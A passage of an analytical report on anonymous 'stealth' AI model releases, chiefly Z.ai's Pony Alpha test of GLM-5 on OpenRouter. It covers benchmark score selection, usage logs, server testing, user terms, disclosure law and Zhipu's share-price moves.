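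Meta advertised an Arena score for Llama 4 Maverick that came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, rather than from the model developers could download. The votes may all have been fair, but developers could learn little from the score about the model they got.

A lab that tests several variants and publishes only the highest score will usually overstate that model's quality, even if the variants are equally good and no vote is biased. Each score is the variant's true value plus a random error, which depends on the prompts and voters it happened to get. If ten equally good variants have independent errors that follow the same normal distribution, the highest score will be, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above the true value.

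The researchers entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the Canadian company Cohere, on Arena. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were around 21 points. If those are the usual 95 percent margins, the standard deviation is about 11 points, so a 17-point gap between identical copies is ordinary. The best of ten copies would score about 17 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 22 points too high.

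Real variants differ, so part of a winner's lead is usually genuine. In a second trial, two versions of a larger Aya model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, and some of that gap could reflect a real preference among voters. The researchers also simulated the advantage of choosing among many variants, but they inconsistently report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. The simulated variants also differ in true quality, so neither figure measures luck alone.

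Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise and had complained about how rarely Arena showed its models. They disclose this, and the basic statistical point doesn't depend on it. They would keep private testing, since labs have good reasons to try out models before a release, but they recommend a public limit, for example three variants at a time, and permanent publication of every score.

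The calculation with ten variants doesn't apply to Pony Alpha's test on OpenRouter. Z.ai listed one model under that name and published no score from the test, so it couldn't pick the highest of several scores. But Ahmed mentioned coming across Pony Alpha in Arena's blind comparisons. If that is right, Z.ai may have tested other variants there too, and the caution would apply to GLM-5's later Arena ranking.

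Z.ai could still be selective about what it reported. The company had promised GLM-5 in January and would almost certainly have launched it whatever developers thought of Pony Alpha. But it wrote about the test in its technical report after it knew the reception had been good, and it could have left the test out if developers had disliked the model.

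## What a lab learns from free use, and what users give up

Pony Alpha's users provided data in exchange for free access, and OpenRouter has run stealth releases on similar terms from the start. In *"Stealth" model* (2025), its notice for Quasar Alpha, the company told users it would log everything so that it and the lab could see how people used the model and where the model could improve.

The value of this data helps explain why stealth models are free, but a lab can collect it without hiding its name. In August 2025 xAI released an anonymous coding model called sonic, then revealed about a week later that it was Grok Code Fast 1. According to Kilo Code's *"Sonic" = Grok Code Fast*, the model would stay free for at least another week after the reveal, and users could opt in to sharing their data to help improve it.

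### What the logs contain

A coding agent's logs include the model's tool calls and their results as well as what people type. To open a file or run a test, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and the values to pass to it. The agent carries out the request and sends back the result. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist or leaves out a value, the next prompt will contain an error message. A provider can find these failures by searching its logs, even if no user reports them. It can also find edits that the agent couldn't apply, tests that failed after a change, and messages in which users complained that something was still broken.

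Even a short test could supply many failures. About 8,000 agent jobs of 100 steps each would account for Pony Alpha's reported first-day traffic. If each step included one tool call and 2.33 percent of the calls failed, the lowest failure rate VentureBeat reported for GLM-5 in March, that day's logs would contain nearly 19,000 failed calls. By comparison, Z.ai's private test of tool use, described in *GLM-5*, has 200 cases.

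But a failed call becomes a useful test case only after someone works out what the model should have done. Z.ai's team gave each of its 200 cases a verified correct call, so a program could check whether a model chose the right tool and passed it the right values. The team also reviewed and rewrote the cases several times to remove ambiguity. For its 450 cases on following instructions, it wrote checklists of the required steps, conditions and formats, and human experts filtered the results. This work probably limits how much a lab can learn in a week more than the number of logged failures does.

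Real traffic also shows how a model behaves in different coding agents. Each agent describes its tools differently and may require edits in a different format, so a model can work well in one and repeatedly fail in another. A lab can test the popular agents itself, but a release on OpenRouter also reaches less common ones, along with unusual settings and programming languages. Developers working on their own projects also produce long sessions that are hard to imitate. Such sessions would have been especially useful for GLM-5, since chained tasks were its clearest weakness.

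Logs also leave out a lot. If a session stops after an answer, the developer may have been satisfied or given up and switched to another model. The provider usually can't see whether the code was still in use a month later.

### How labs have used the feedback

The clearest documented example of a lab changing a model during a stealth release is sonic. According to xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1* (2025), the team watched community channels during the test and "deployed multiple new model checkpoints to address feedback". xAI doesn't mention training on users' logged prompts or say which faults the new checkpoints fixed.

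OpenAI has been less specific about Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha, its two anonymous tests of GPT-4.1. Michelle Pokrass, who led an OpenAI team that worked on the later stages of training, discussed them on the Latent Space podcast episode *GPT 4.1* (2025). Pokrass said the team wanted as much developer feedback as possible to make sure the model worked well in practice, and called the feedback from OpenRouter "super helpful". The interviewers didn't ask what OpenAI had changed because of it, and Pokrass gave no example.

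OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* describes how developers' feedback led the company to test whether the model followed format instructions, carried out steps in order, avoided things it had been told not to do, and admitted when it lacked information. OpenAI doesn't credit the anonymous tests with any of this. It does name companies that tried GPT-4.1 before launch, several of which measured the results on their own work. Blue J, a tax-research company, found the model 53 percent more accurate than GPT-4o on its hardest problems. A known tester with a fixed set of tasks can tell a lab exactly what has improved, while an anonymous test reaches far more people but produces reports that are harder to compare.

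Even less is documented about Pony Alpha. *GLM-5* praises the feedback from the test but names no fault that the test uncovered. The team writes that the failures in its two private test sets came from users in "production" settings, which more naturally describes Z.ai's existing products than a five-day trial of an unreleased model. Some cases could have come from Pony Alpha, since the team was adding results to its report as late as 15 February, but the report does not link any of them to the test.

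Z.ai also had little time to retrain the model. It published GLM-5's weights on 11 February, so it had at most five days to apply anything it learned from the test. GLM-5's later training had several stages in sequence, plus a step to keep the model from losing earlier skills, and Z.ai could hardly have repeated all of that in time. A small correction might have been possible, since xAI deployed new checkpoints of sonic in about a week, though some of those may already have been in training. Z.ai could also have changed the hidden instructions or server settings without changing the weights. The logs would have been more useful for later models, such as GLM-5-Turbo in March, though this is an inference.

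A lab can also use a test to decide whether to launch a model. GitKraken's *What Are Stealth Models?*, a blog post from a programming-tools company, suggests that a lab can quietly withdraw a model that performs badly or costs too much to run, without harming its reputation. The post counts 19 stealth models on OpenRouter and says that 8 had never been publicly identified. Its list of identified models leaves out Quasar and Optimus, so the number of unidentified ones may be lower. Labs may have abandoned some of these models as failures, or launched them later without mentioning their codenames. This motive is weak for Pony Alpha because Z.ai had already promised GLM-5.

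### Testing the servers

Labonne called Pony Alpha "a live stress test with real users". Z.ai mentions only feedback in its account, so this is an outsider's interpretation, but it is reasonable because serving a large model to coding agents is hard to simulate well. The server stores intermediate results for the text the model has already read, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole history at every step. These results take up a great deal of memory when a job fills a 200,000-token window. When an agent pauses to run a program, the server has to either keep the results in case the agent returns or discard them to make room for another user.

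The best choice depends on how long real agents pause, how much of each prompt repeats the previous one, and how many jobs arrive together. xAI says its servers regularly reused stored results more than 90 percent of the time when its partners' agents used Grok Code Fast 1. A lab could estimate such figures by replaying old traffic, but a new model may change the load by writing longer answers or calling tools more often than the old one.

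When Z.ai launched GLM-5 in February, it said that its computing capacity was limited and gave coding subscribers access in stages. The anonymous test could have helped it estimate how many subscribers its machines could serve, but the test also used some of that capacity on people who weren't paying. Z.ai has not said how it weighed the two, or whether the test affected the staged launch.

The evidence is much better for Ox Alpha, Z.ai's anonymous test in August. Yicai Global reports that Z.ai called the test its first attempt to run a cluster of Chinese chips under large-scale traffic. Z.ai said hardware efficiency and cost per token were comparable to those of mainstream Nvidia chips. All About Industries says the cluster had more than 100,000 chips and that Z.ai wrote special software to work around their limited memory.

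If the August test was the first of its kind, Pony Alpha either ran mainly on other hardware or didn't have enough traffic to count as large-scale. Z.ai had at least prepared the model for Chinese chips. *GLM-5* describes work with seven platforms, including Huawei's Ascend. To fit the model on a single Ascend machine, the team stored each expert weight in 4 bits and most other weights in 8. The paper reports that this machine performed about as well as a cluster of two international graphics processors and halved the cost of long jobs, but it doesn't identify the chips that served Pony Alpha.

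Ox Alpha's traffic was far larger. It processed about 23.2 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in its first days, up to 25 August, and All About Industries cites a Chinese report of more than 50 trillion, which presumably includes OpenCode. Fifty trillion tokens in six days would be about 8 trillion a day, roughly 200 times Pony Alpha's reported first day but only about a twelfth of the 100 trillion a day that OpenCode had advertised as the model's capacity. Peak demand must have been higher than the average, but Z.ai hasn't published peak figures, so outsiders can't tell how close the cluster came to its limit.

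They can't check the comparison with Nvidia either. Z.ai didn't name the chips, and it had an interest in showing that Chinese hardware was good enough. If Z.ai's account of the hardware is accurate, the test shows that the cluster could serve a popular model for about a week.

Such a test is expensive. At the prices Z.ai later charged for the same model, 50 trillion tokens would have cost users at least $7.5 million before any discount for repeated input. GitKraken argues that feedback and usage data "more than" repay a lab for free access, but gives no figures. For Ox Alpha, much of the return was probably the chance to test a new cluster.

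A load test would work just as well under the company's own name. Anonymity mainly limits the damage if something goes wrong. Users who lose access to a free, unnamed model have less to complain about than paying GLM customers, and journalists have no company to blame, at least until the reveal. GitKraken similarly argues that Z.ai released Ox Alpha anonymously because it was trying image and video input for the first time and could have got it wrong, although Z.ai already had another model that could process video.

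### Keeping the maker's name out of the replies

A model gateway has to hide the lab's identity in places most users never look. According to Roo Code, OpenRouter prepared OpenAI's first anonymous test in about 24 hours. Every reply carries an identification code, and OpenAI's codes begin with a recognisable string of letters. Error messages are another clue because each company formats them differently. OpenRouter changed the codes and disguised the error format before the replies reached users.

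OpenRouter couldn't easily hide how the model split text into tokens or structured its tool calls, and people on Twitter soon noticed both. On the Latent Space episode, one of the hosts recalled that the model had been "very obviously OpenAI" once they saw what was apparently the usual prefix of the company's ID codes. If so, OpenRouter had missed some replies or changed the codes too late.

Disguised errors can also make faults harder for developers to fix. The lab can still see its original message, which may identify exactly which part of a request was wrong, but developers see a generic one that may show only that the request failed.

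### What users agree to

OpenRouter's rules for stealth models became much more detailed after Pony Alpha. According to ConductAtlas (2026), which records changes to companies' terms, OpenRouter's general terms first referred to a separate agreement for stealth models on 7 July 2026, five months after the test. During the test, Pony Alpha's page carried the short notice about logging, and OpenRouter's general terms also applied.

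The current version, OpenRouter's *Stealth Program End User License Agreement* (2026), dates from 14 September. It grants free access "in consideration for the provision of your User Content", so the exchange of data for use is now an explicit contract. Users accept that OpenRouter may withhold the provider's name and origin. They also give OpenRouter a permanent, irrevocable licence to their prompts and the model's answers.

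If the model's page discloses training, the agreement lets the lab keep all the data and use it to train, evaluate and improve the stealth model that the user tried, but for no other purpose. The agreement doesn't specify whether a successor counts as the same model, which matters because Z.ai develops each GLM model partly from earlier ones. A user would also find it very hard to discover a breach, especially by a company whose name OpenRouter hasn't disclosed.

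OpenRouter also replaces each user's identity with a code and forbids labs from working out who the user is. This protects the name on the account, but the prompts themselves often contain names. Source code may include a programmer's email address, a company's internal web addresses or the password to a database. A coding agent chooses many of the files it reads, so a developer may send such details without noticing.

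The user is largely responsible for this. Anyone who uses a stealth model promises that they have every permission needed to share the material, and OpenRouter bans health, financial and other sensitive information. An employee who tries a model on an employer's code without permission breaks that promise. The agreement also generally forbids using the models on behalf of someone else, which could rule out a freelancer's work for a client.

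Another rule forbids users from publishing "confidential technical information regarding the performance" of a stealth model. OpenRouter doesn't define "confidential". An ordinary review is probably allowed, since the company invites people to try the models and discuss them, but publishing detailed speed measurements or token counts might break the rule.

Terms also differ between models. The provider of Crouton Alpha, the anonymous model that OpenRouter added in November, may keep prompts and answers but doesn't use them for training. A lab can evidently find an anonymous test worthwhile without getting training data from it, although it can still study the logs for other purposes.

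Even if an anonymous provider promises not to train on users' data, users can't know which country's courts and security services could demand the logs, or whom to ask to delete them. This may not matter much for a hobby project, but it is a more serious problem for a European company that handles customers' personal data. EU privacy law normally requires the company to know whether the data will leave the EU and what protects them if they do. OpenRouter marks Pony Alpha as unavailable through its option for keeping requests within the EU, so companies that depended on that option couldn't use the model.

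Xi adds that companies can't properly assess the risk of relying on a supplier they can't identify. But a name alone isn't enough. In an audit Xi cites of unofficial services that claimed to offer well-known models, 45.83 percent of the identity checks failed. A named model bought directly from its maker is easier to trust, mainly because the customer knows whom to hold responsible.

### No model card and no fixed model

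Labs often publish a model card with a new model, describing its intended uses, known weaknesses and safety tests. A lab can't easily do this during a stealth release, because the card would identify the lab. xAI linked to the model card for Grok Code Fast 1 when it announced the model, about a week after developers had started using it under the name sonic. Z.ai's technical report on GLM-5 also came after the test. Pony Alpha's users had one sentence on the model's strengths and nothing on its weaknesses. For example, they couldn't check whether anyone had tested how readily the model would follow malicious instructions hidden in a web page, which is a danger when an agent can run commands on a developer's computer.

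The lab can also change the model without notice. A developer who tests sonic on Monday may be using a different checkpoint under the same codename by Friday. The change might fix one fault and introduce another. Named models change too, but many labs offer dated versions that customers can keep using for months.

Users also can't count on keeping access. OpenRouter may remove a stealth model without warning. In *Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha Reveal* (2025), it announced that it had shut down both models immediately when OpenAI launched GPT-4.1. Further requests to them returned an error. OpenRouter chose not to redirect these requests to GPT-4.1, since that would have started charging people who thought they were using a free model. This was fair to users, but it stopped any automated work that depended on the old names. GLM-5's open weights gave Pony Alpha's users a more lasting replacement,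 though not necessarily the exact model they had tested.

### What the law requires labs to publish

The European Union and California both require some developers to publish information about new models. Neither law has a special rule for anonymous releases, so whether the requirements apply depends largely on whether a free test counts as a release.

Under the EU's AI Act, the maker of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of the material it used for training. It must also prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, but it doesn't have to make that public. These duties begin when the maker puts the model on the EU market, and giving it away can count if the maker does so as part of its business. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, except testing in real-world conditions. A lab could argue that a week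 on OpenRouter is still development. Others could argue that the model looks much like a product, since anyone can use it for ordinary work. The Act relaxes the documentation duties for models with open weights, but Pony Alpha's weights were still private during the test.

California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires a developer to publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model. The report must describe the model's intended uses and restrictions and give the public a way to contact the developer, which would be difficult to do anonymously. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks. But the law doesn't count giving others access to a model as deployment if the access is primarily for developing or evaluating the model. A lab could argue that this exception covers a stealth release, though it is less clear that the argument would succeed when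 thousands of people are using the model for their own projects.

SB 53 probably didn't cover Pony Alpha in any case. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A common estimate multiplies the parameters a model uses on each token by the number of training tokens, and then by six. For GLM-5 this gives

6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (28.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁴,

or about a fifteenth of California's threshold. The estimate leaves out some of the later training, but that is unlikely to make up the difference. It is also below the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risks and adds safety duties. An anonymous test of a larger model from OpenAI or xAI could raise the question under both laws.

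## Publicity and Zhipu's share price

Fairer feedback and publicity are the two motives that depend on hiding the maker's name. In its account of the test, Z.ai mentions only fairer feedback. But the test brought the company a lot of attention, and its shares more than doubled in the week of the launch.

### How an anonymous release attracts attention

When a good model appears on OpenRouter without a named maker, users post guesses about who built it and argue over them, which spreads the codename. Because the model is free, it also draws heavy traffic and climbs the platform's popularity chart, which gives people another reason to write about it. The lab can take credit at the reveal if developers like the model, or say nothing and let the codename disappear if they don't.

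Users argued over who had made Pony Alpha. Lv (2026), in *Zhipu's Stock Pops After Chinese AI Startup Upgrades Flagship Model*, reported for the Chinese business news service Yicai that the model had topped OpenRouter's popularity rankings that week. After Z.ai said it had made the model, reviewers retold the story. Labonne's launch review, *GLM-5*, has a section called "The Pony Alpha Saga" and describes the backstory as "too good to skip".

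Z.ai's second anonymous test shows more directly how a hidden name can produce extra coverage. The Next Web published its first article about Ox Alpha on a Saturday, when nobody knew who ran the model, and its second, *The stealth model that beat DeepSeek belongs to Zhipu*, the following Wednesday, when Z.ai said the model was its own. A routine launch of this smaller model, twelve days after GLM-5.3, would probably have received one article at most. Some of the attention was unwelcome, since the second article also reported that researchers had found a narrow censorship blacklist.

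The idea that a lab can quietly drop a failed model is only an inference, and a weak one in Pony Alpha's case. By 10 February the Chinese press was reporting that Pony Alpha was Z.ai's promised GLM-5, so the company could hardly have denied that the model was its own.

People guessing who made an anonymous model can also credit a rival, at least for a while. Much of the early excitement about Xiaomi's Hunter Alpha, for example, came from the belief that DeepSeek had made it.

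### From developers' posts to the state broadcaster

Two days after davedean's post linked Pony Alpha to Z.ai, the story reached the Chinese financial press. Taibo's *Insiders* (2026), a news item from the evening of 10 February, cited unnamed sources who said that Z.ai had a confidential project under way and that Pony Alpha was the upcoming GLM-5. Wallstreetcn's *Another shift in the programming AI landscape*, published about three hours later, credited the insider report to Yicai.

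Taibo also cited the hint from Kilo's advertisement as evidence and concluded that Pony Alpha was probably either DeepSeek V4 or GLM-5. Neither article identifies the insiders or says whether Z.ai had approved their disclosures, so the leak could have been deliberate publicity or a breach of confidence.

Wallstreetcn added the technical clues that developers had collected and wrote that, according to OpenRouter data, over 91 percent of community users believed Pony Alpha was a test version of GLM-5. It didn't explain how the figure was measured, and Z.ai's own count was about 45 percent. The higher figure may come from a later or much narrower group of users, but it is too poorly documented to rely on.

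The American technology press also covered the story before Z.ai confirmed it. The Information's Juro Osawa reported that Z.ai was rolling out a new model "in stealth mode" and that Pony Alpha was GLM-5. The article was probably published by 11 February, because a brokerage's news headline from that day uses almost the same wording.

CGTN left all of this out. It reported that developers watched "in astonishment" as Pony Alpha spent days building a usable compiler, a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run. It said Silicon Valley wondered whether the model came from OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek, and then learned that it "was, in fact, Chinese". CGTN didn't name the developer who built the compiler. It also exaggerated the surprise, since most of the guesses Z.ai counted named a Chinese lab.

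CGTN also argued that Chinese AI was changing irreversibly from a follower into an "infrastructure definer". A five-day test of one model can't support so broad a claim. But the test's anonymity suited the story, because it let CGTN present foreign developers as admiring a Chinese model before they knew where it came from, which a launch under Z.ai's own name couldn't have done.

### The shares from 6 to 13 February

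The table shows the closing price of Z.ai's shares, listed as Knowledge Atlas, on each trading day, the change from the previous close and the largest reported rise during the day.

| Date | Close (HK$) | Change | Largest rise during the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 6 February | about 199–206 | −6.1% | – |
| Monday 9 February | about 278 | about +35% to +40% | – |
| Tuesday 10 February | about 318 | over +14% | over +21% |
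| Wednesday 11 February | 312.40 | −1.7% | over +10% |
| Thursday 12 February | 402.00 | +28.7% | +42% |
| Friday 13 February | about 475–490 | about +18% to +22% | at least +22% |

The two exact closes come from the brokerage Tiger Trade, and Lv also gives HK$402 for the 12th. The others are estimates from percentages in news reports. For example, Stock News' *KNOWLEDGE ATLAS Shares Surge Over 10% Again Ahead of GLM-5 Launch* quoted the shares at HK$340 during trading on 11 February, up 6.99 percent, so the previous close must have been

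340 / 1.0699 ≈ 317.8.

Deep News' *Shares of AI Model Pioneer Surge Over 21% During Trading* says the shares closed over 14 percent higher that day, which puts Monday's close at about HK$278. The figures for the two Fridays are less certain because they are calculated from rounded gains over several days.

The blog Old Zhang's AI Learning claimed that GLM-5 had "already caused a near-40% jump" in the shares. It described the model as still on its way, so it was presumably referring to Monday 9 February. The shares did rise by about that much that day, but the blog offers no evidence that GLM-5 was the cause. CGTN also reported a rise of 40 percent in a single day, but seems to have meant Thursday the 12th, after the launch. The shares were up 42 percent at their peak that day and closed 28.7 percent higher.

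Reports of the weekly gain also differ. Bloomberg's *Zhipu’s 120% surge in HK highlights China’s new AI market favorites* (2026), published on Friday afternoon before the market closed, reported about 120 percent. Deep News' *AI Firm's Stock Soars 138% in Five Days, A-Share Listing Advances* (2026) reported more than 138 percent at the close, which fits the daily figures better.

### What else could have moved the price

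The strongest evidence that Pony Alpha affected Zhipu's share price is the jump on Monday 9 February, the first trading day after the weekend when developers tried the model and began to identify it as GLM-5. Investors had known for a month that GLM-5 was coming. Zhitong Finance's *Zhi Spectrum (02513) rose more than 9% intraday* (2026), whose title mistranslates Zhipu's name, reported Tang Jie's letter announcing it on 8 January, the first day the shares traded. That announcement can't easily explain a jump a month later, whereas Pony Alpha gave investors a new reason to think that GLM-5 was good and nearly ready.

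Other events that day could also have affected the share price. *Hang Seng Jumps 1.8% at Close* (Husna, 2026) reports that Hong Kong's main share index rose after a sharp fall on Friday, with gains in every sector. Z.ai had lost 6.1 percent that Friday, so a rise of about 6.5 percent would only have recovered that loss. *Xi visits IT innovation park in Beijing* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that President Xi Jinping toured a technology park that morning, which investors could have read as support for the industry. Neither event seems large enough to explain a rise of 35 percent or more in one company. But the public code for GLM-5 also suggested that the launch was near, and investors could have reacted to that without hearing of Pony Alpha.

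Wallstreetcn credited Pony Alpha with the entire 60 percent rise over Monday and Tuesday. The evidence for Tuesday is weaker. According to headlines from that day, the American bank JPMorgan had begun covering Z.ai and its competitor MiniMax, and Bloomberg later reported that both were among the bank's top picks. Many other AI-related shares also rose sharply. China Literature, an online publisher, gained over 15 percent, slightly more than Z.ai.

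The insider report probably had little to do with Tuesday's rise. Taibo's item appeared at 19:33, more than three hours after the Hong Kong market normally closes, and mentioned the day's record share price. If Yicai published the original report earlier that day, it could have affected the last hours of trading, but not Monday's jump. On Wednesday, Stock News cited the report while the shares were briefly up by more than 10 percent, but they ended the day lower.

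After the launch and the reveal late that night, the shares opened 8.8 percent higher on Thursday and kept rising. In the Reuters report *China's Zhipu AI hits fresh high on new model launch, government push*, Kwok linked the rise to the new model and to Premier Li Qiang's call on Wednesday for a broad push in AI. AAStocks (2026), a Hong Kong financial news service, added that Z.ai had raised the price of its coding subscription by at least 30 percent. Neither mentioned Pony Alpha, nor did Bloomberg in its report on the week. The reveal itself gave investors little new information because the link between Pony Alpha and GLM-5 was already known.

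The price rise mattered to investors because it suggested that customers were willing to pay more for the product. In a later results filing, Knowledge Atlas confirmed that it raised prices by 30 percent in February and ended its discounts for first-time buyers. It reported more than 242,000 paying developers. CGTN says the subscription sold out immediately at launch and that Z.ai had to limit purchases. Pony Alpha may have brought in some of those customers, but Z.ai hasn't said how many subscribers had tried it.

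MiniMax's shares give a rough idea of how much the whole sector contributed to Z.ai's rise. They rose by around 40 percent in the same week, while Bloomberg reported little change in the Hang Seng Tech Index, which tracks large technology companies in Hong Kong. Investors were evidently enthusiastic about newly listed AI developers in particular. Z.ai's shares rose about three times as much as MiniMax's by Bloomberg's figures, but the anonymous test can't be credited with all of the difference, which also includes the effects of GLM-5 itself, the higher subscription price and Z.ai's plans for a second listing in Shanghai.

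Bloomberg also suggested that thin trading had exaggerated the movements. On Thursday investors traded 6.81 million Z.ai shares, worth HK$2.65 billion and about 3 percent of those available in Hong Kong. The day's rise added about HK$40 billion to the company's market value, because the new price applied to all 446 million shares. When so few shares trade, a fairly small group of eager buyers can have a large effect on the price. Vey-Sern Ling of the private bank Union Bancaire Privée told Bloomberg that many small investors were interested because Z.ai was among the first companies of its kind to list.

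Even if Pony Alpha caused much of Monday's rise, its secrecy may not have been the reason. Investors learned something about GLM-5 from developers' praise before its launch, and they could have learned the same from a preview under Z.ai's own name. The mystery may have spread that praise further, or made it more convincing because it seemed independent of the brand, but the share price is not enough evidence to separate these effects.

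### Company statements and later prices

Z.ai is not known to have made a stock-exchange announcement about that week's price movements, and no regulator is known to have commented on them. None of the news reports accuses the company of using the test or the leak to influence its share price. Z.ai did have an ordinary reason to want good publicity, since it was preparing to sell shares in Shanghai and a higher price would let it raise more money.

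Support from Zhipu's banks can't account for the rise in its share price. After a company lists, its banks may buy shares for a few weeks to keep the price from falling. Knowledge Atlas' *Full Exercise of the Over-Allotment Option* (2026) reported the end of that period in early February, just before Pony Alpha appeared.

Enthusiasm for AI companies continued after the launch week, though Z.ai was no longer always the favourite. On Monday 16 February, MiniMax rose by 25 percent and Z.ai by 4.7 percent, according to Bloomberg's *MiniMax shares surge 25% in HK* (2026). In June, as Chang and Feng reported in the *South China Morning Post*, Z.ai's shares reached HK$2,980, about six times their price at the end of the launch week. By 6 November they had fallen to HK$426.20, according to the market-data service etnet (2026). An investor who bought at the close on 13 February and held until then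 would have lost roughly a tenth of the investment.
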